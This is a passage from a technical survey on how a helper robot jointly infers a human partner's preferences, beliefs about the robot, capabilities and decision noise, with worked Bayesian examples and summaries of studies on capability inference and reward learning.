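The comparison robot never changed its policy, so the simulations are better evidence that varying the policy helps than that any particular way of choosing policies does. The simulated person also knew each new policy as soon as the robot adopted it. A real person might need several episodes to notice that the doors now open differently, and an observer who assumed she already knew would misread her route until then.

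### Inferring capability when the goal is known

In the lifting example, once the observer knew q, he could infer from the woman's effort how much help she expected. A robot that knows the goal can use similar reasoning to work out what a partner can do.

Suppose two partners, each with q = 1, lift 3⅓ of the 10 units each. If one of them can lift no more than 2, the other will lift 4. An observer who watched only the weaker partner might think she was being lazy, but the stronger partner's extra effort is a second sign of the weaker partner's limit. If that limit were 4, neither partner's behaviour would reveal it, because she would lift only 3⅓ anyway. With a load of 18, each would lift 6 if she could, so a limit of 4 would affect what they do.

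Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, built a method on this idea. A helper robot watches a demonstrator work with a partner whose physical limits it doesn't know. It then takes the demonstrator's place and does a new task with the same partner. To interpret what it saw, the helper assumes that each of the two responds noisily to the other:

π_D(a_D | s, c) ∝ exp(E[Q_c(s, a_D, a_P)] / τ_D), averaging over the partner's actions;

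π_P(a_P | s, c) ∝ exp(E[Q_c(s, a_D, a_P)] / τ_P), averaging over the demonstrator's actions.

D is the demonstrator, P the partner and c the partner's capability. Q_c measures how much a pair of actions helps with the task when the partner has capability c. The τs control the noise and correspond to 1/β. Each policy depends on the other, so changing c changes both. The helper computes these policies for every candidate c and gives more probability to the candidates under which the recorded actions of both the demonstrator and the partner were likely.

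Ye and colleagues tested this on three carrying tasks. In the simplest, two agents push the ends of a rod on a flat surface, and one can push only in certain directions. In the second, two robot arms on fixed bases carry a beam, and one arm's joints move too slowly or not far enough. The third puts the arms on mobile bases, which may have limits of their own. The helper had between 172 and 2,665 candidate capabilities to choose from, depending on the task.

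Watching both partners usually made the inferred limits more accurate. Ye and colleagues measured error as the share of wrong entries in the inferred description of the limits. With the fixed arms, error after one demonstration was 3.1 percent when the helper watched both partners and 6.8 percent when it watched only the constrained one. With the mobile arms, error after eight demonstrations was 0.9 and 4.2 percent, respectively. With the rod, watching both partners gave a large advantage after one or two demonstrations but none after four, by which time the constrained partner's actions were enough to infer the limits.

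The new tasks had obstacles in the way, so the helper could not simply repeat what it had seen:

| What the helper used | Rod | Fixed arms | Mobile arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True limits | 96.3% | 88.9% | 70.4% |
| Inferred limits | 92.6% | 85.2% | 63.0% |
| No information about limits | 51.9% | 0% | 25.9% |
| Copied behaviour | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The copying program managed some of the tasks that had no obstacles, but it could not work out what this partner could do in a new situation.

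All the agents were simulated robots, and Ye and colleagues generated the demonstrations with the same formulas that the helper used to interpret them. The helper also knew the goal and could see everything. These conditions made inference easier. A person who lifts less because her back hurts won't follow the formulas as exactly.

### Capability inference with people

In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) describe a partner by a list of things she can or can't do, such as handling plates or chopping vegetables. Their robot draws possible lists at random, plans how the team would do the task with each, and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. If she can chop in 80 percent of the remaining lists, the robot gives an 80 percent probability that she can chop. It uses the same list for later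 tasks, on the assumption that her abilities stay the same.

In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the error fell almost to zero within five tasks. The robot learned faster than one that assumed its partner had only the abilities it had seen, because it also learned from the actions she avoided. If it would make sense for her to pick up the blanket and she never does, perhaps she can't. This inference was safe because the robot knew exactly how much the simulated partner minded each action. Without that knowledge, it couldn't rule out that she just dislikes folding blankets.

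In a version of Overcooked with 10 capabilities, it was harder to infer which ones the simulated partners had. After five tasks, the robot was still wrong about 18 to 20 percent of them. It assigned its partner fewer impossible jobs, but for two of the three types of partner, its plans conflicted with hers about as often as before. There are many equally good ways to make a salad, so knowing what she can do isn't enough to predict which one she will choose.

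Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 15 people playing 225 rounds with certain actions blocked. Their play rarely resembled the one plan the robot had computed for each list, so the robot rejected nearly all the lists, including correct ones. A second version compared people's play with up to 50 different plans for each list. Its error was 29, 39 and 27 percent in the three conditions, compared with 49, 75 and 46 percent for the first version.

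The improvement is large, but the result is still poor. In the first condition, participants couldn't handle any of the three vegetables, and in the third they couldn't handle either plate or deliver the dish. In each case they lacked three of the ten capabilities, so an observer who assumed they could do everything would have been wrong 30 percent of the time. Tisnikar and colleagues conclude that capability alone doesn't predict behaviour when several strategies work, and suggest estimating capabilities and preferences together.

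### Estimating preference, belief and noise together

With a robot partner, the observer has three things to estimate: what the person wants (θ), what she believes the robot can do (b), and how noisily she chooses (β). By Bayes' rule,

P(θ, b, β | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(θ) P(b) P(β) × P(a₁ | s₁, θ, b, β) × … × P(a_T | s_T, θ, b, β).

Each factor after the priors is the noisily rational formula, with her action's value calculated for the robot policy she expects if she believes b. Kleine Büning and colleagues use the same formula without b because the person in their task knows the robot's policy.

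The wine glass example shows the effect of including b. As before, safely clearing a glass earns 3, and breaking it loses her either 9 or, if it is an heirloom, 33. The observer considers the two losses equally likely. Now he is also unsure how reliable she thinks the robot is, and considers it equally likely that she expects it to succeed 90% or 70% of the time. For simplicity, we assume he knows that β is 1.

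| A broken glass costs her | She expects the robot to succeed | Chance that she takes the glass | Probability after she takes it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 14% | 6% |
| 9 | 70% | 65% | 27% |
| 33 | 90% | 65% | 27% |
| 33 | 70% | almost 100% | 41% |

His probability that the glass is an heirloom rises to 68 percent. It rose to 82 percent when he knew that she expected the robot to succeed nine times in ten, so he learns less from her action when he is unsure what she believes about the robot. If he keeps watching and finds that she takes the glass on 65 percent of evenings, he can rule out the first and last rows. The two middle rows remain equally likely, so his probability returns to 50 percent.

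He can tell the two explanations apart by watching her with an object whose value he knows. Suppose a jam jar is as hard to carry as the glass, and that for anyone, clearing it has a reward of 3 and breaking it a reward of −9. She will leave the jar to the robot 86 percent of the time if she thinks the robot succeeds nine times in ten, and 35 percent of the time if she thinks it succeeds seven times in ten. If she leaves the jar to the robot on three evenings and keeps the same opinion of the robot, his probability that the glass is an heirloom rises to 93 percent.

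### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) use the same strategy in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* to infer a person's beliefs about how the world works. They first watch her do tasks with known rewards and look for the transition function under which her actions make the most sense. They then use this function, instead of the true one, to infer what she wants in other tasks.

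Watching someone do one known task is usually not enough to infer what she believes her actions do. If she walks north while trying to reach a flag in the east, she may believe that every step, in any direction, takes her to the flag. This belief would explain anything she does. Reddy and colleagues reduce the problem by using several tasks, since the same beliefs then have to explain her behaviour with flags in different places. They also try assuming that her beliefs aren't too far from reality, which helps when they aren't.

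In a simulated grid, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) failed to learn the rewards of people with wrong beliefs, but IRL succeeded when it used learned estimates of those beliefs. Estimating rewards and beliefs together, without the known tasks, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which players often fail to allow for gravity. The program inferred that people played as though the game were slower than it was. It then worked out where each player was trying to go and chose the controls that would actually take the lander there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

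This is only indirect evidence that the program had found the players' beliefs. The help also reduced the lander's average speed by 30 percent, which might make the game easier for anyone. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the players' true beliefs, and that players may understand the physics well but plan with a simpler version because it takes less thought.

### Wrong beliefs about the robot

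Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, estimate both unknowns from people's ratings of what a robot does. In one of their examples, a robot vacuum cleaner avoids the living room because it can't grip hardwood, and its owner, who doesn't know this, gives it a low rating. If the robot assumed that the rating reflected only her preferences, it might conclude that she disliked how it cleaned the other rooms.

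The method assumes that the owner imagines how the robot ought to behave, given what she wants (the reward) and what she thinks it can do (her belief). It also assumes that the closer the robot's actions are to this, the higher she rates them. It then searches for the combination of reward and belief that best explains all her ratings.

People with different preferences and beliefs can approve of very similar behaviour. In the simulations, a robot moves around a grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another, and some of the simulated people think that its "up" and "down" actions are swapped. Someone with this belief who wants the robot in the top left corner will mostly approve when it chooses "down", and so will someone with correct beliefs who wants it in the bottom left corner. But when the robot is already in the top row, the first person wants it to go left and thinks that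 "down" would waste a move, while the second is happy with either. Ratings of many different paths are more likely to include squares where the two people disagree.

Gong and Zhang report that their method recovered people's preferences better than methods that assumed people's beliefs were correct, both in simulation and in a user study where the robot's appearance misled people. The other methods sometimes inferred the opposite of what people wanted.

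A randomized trial supports the assumption behind this work. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026), 211 people helped a cartoon elf plan routes to a cookie across ground with dangerous holes. In the instructions, some were told that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf try a route, so experience couldn't change their beliefs.

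The instructions changed how likely people thought the elf was to slip, and this changed their feedback whether they chose between two routes, corrected a route or interrupted one. Someone who sends the elf the long way round may therefore do so because they fear the ice, not because they prefer longer routes. Most participants were from one university, and their beliefs were about the ground rather than a partner. Some may have followed the tone of the instructions, although Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground without telling people which route to take.

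### What the observer has to know already

To use the joint formula, the observer needs a record of actions, a list of possible preferences that includes the true one, a range of plausible beliefs about the robot, and some idea of how noisy people's choices are. He also needs an assumption about how the last three are related. Multiplying their priors treats them as independent, but a woman who treasures her glasses may have watched the robot more carefully and so have more accurate beliefs about it.

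If the person's beliefs change while the observer watches, he needs a rule for how they change. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a version of the formula with a belief for every moment, each depending on the state of the world at the time. It then makes the calculation manageable by assuming that the person knows her environment perfectly, so her beliefs match the facts. An observer can't make that assumption about someone with a new robot.

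An observer doesn't need to get a person's beliefs exactly right, because a false belief misleads the observer only if it changes what the person does. In Hong and colleagues' simulations, as the person's mistakes about the environment grew, the error in the inferred reward rose fastest in the same grid where the person's behaviour changed fastest.

Assumptions about rationality are harder to check. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward and a *planner* that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, including mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward can explain any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.

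For example, the woman who lifts 2 units may want the table to go up and plan well, or she may want it to stay on the floor and choose the worst possible plan for keeping it there. She may also have no preference and just always lift 2 units beside this robot. Changing the robot or the load doesn't show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to fit whatever she does next.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't reject strange explanations of a person's behaviour as too complicated. If a sensible explanation combines some reward with some planner, an explanation that reverses both takes only a few extra words and predicts exactly the same behaviour. An explanation in which the person wants nothing can be even simpler than the sensible one, because it leaves out her reasons.

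The formula above avoids this problem by assuming that β is zero or larger, which excludes people who systematically choose what is worse for them. A negative β with all the values reversed would fit a single choice just as well. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and say that nobody can derive them from observation alone. They also point out that people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational. For a robot at a dinner table, it seems safe to assume that a woman carrying glasses to the kitchen isn't trying to leave them on the table, but much less safe to assume that she knows what the robot can do. The observer can investigate what she knows.

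### Choosing a remedy

There are several ways to get the missing information:

| Remedy | What the observer learns | What he has to assume | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch her work alone | What she wants when no partner affects her choices | She wants the same things with the robot | A session without help |
| Swap roles | How she would do the robot's part | The robot should do it in a similar way | Time, and she must be able to do that part |
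| Vary the robot's policy | Which preferences fit all her responses | She knows each policy and responds sensibly | Worse teamwork during the tests |
| Show her the robot's limits | How she acts when her beliefs are accurate | She draws the right conclusions | Time, and perhaps some breakages |
| Ask her | What she expects or wants | She knows the answer and gives it honestly | Interruptions |

For a task like lifting, the simplest remedy is to observe the person working alone, but some jobs need two people, and people's preferences may differ somewhat when they work together. In the ball-dragging experiment by Török and colleagues, when the routes were equally long, people favoured the nearer gap only if they worked alone, so an observer who relied on the solo trials would have predicted the wrong gap for the joint ones.

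Swapping roles gives the robot information about its own part of the task. Kleine Büning and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in which a person and a robot repeatedly change places. The robot learns from the person in one phase and shows her what it has learned in the next. But her way of doing the robot's job suits her own abilities. For example, if she carries glasses two at a time because she has two hands, a robot with a tray shouldn't copy her.

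Varying the robot's policy can produce very precise estimates, but the robot may have to do worse work than it can. In the glasses-and-plates table, one robot could have acted as all four by holding back. This would have lost the team 0.6 on the first evening and 0.6 on the third, compared with the robot doing its best. The variation is also useless if the woman doesn't notice it. If she thinks every robot drops things, she will treat all four the same, and the observer will learn about her preferences only if he knows she thinks this.

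Showing her the robot's limits removes this problem if she understands what she sees. People who have seen one limitation may not guess another, as in the experiment with the bin and the bottle, so a demonstration should involve the thing she is deciding about. The demonstration also changes her beliefs, so the observer can't use it to learn what she believed before, which he would need to know to interpret his earlier recordings.

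Asking is often the easiest method, particularly if the question is about the robot. If the woman who lifts 4 says that she expects the robot to lift 2, the observer can work out that q is 1 without a solo session. Her answer has to be fairly accurate, because he would get a q of 1.33 if she said 3, and 4 if she said 5. She would probably find it harder to put a number on how much she minds a shortfall. An answer is also a kind of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it too, and the observer has to assume that she is trying to tell the truth.

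It therefore seems sensible to ask first what she expects of the robot, then check her answer against a solo session or a heavier load, and vary the robot's policy only if the remaining uncertainty would change what the robot should do. If the observer knows that she values the glasses between 2 and 3 times as much as the plates, a robot that succeeds 80 percent of the time with the glasses and 50 percent with the plates should take the glasses whatever the exact ratio. If the robot improves to 65 percent with the plates, the best division of the work depends on whether the ratio is above or below 2.5, and another test may be justified even if it results in a broken plate.
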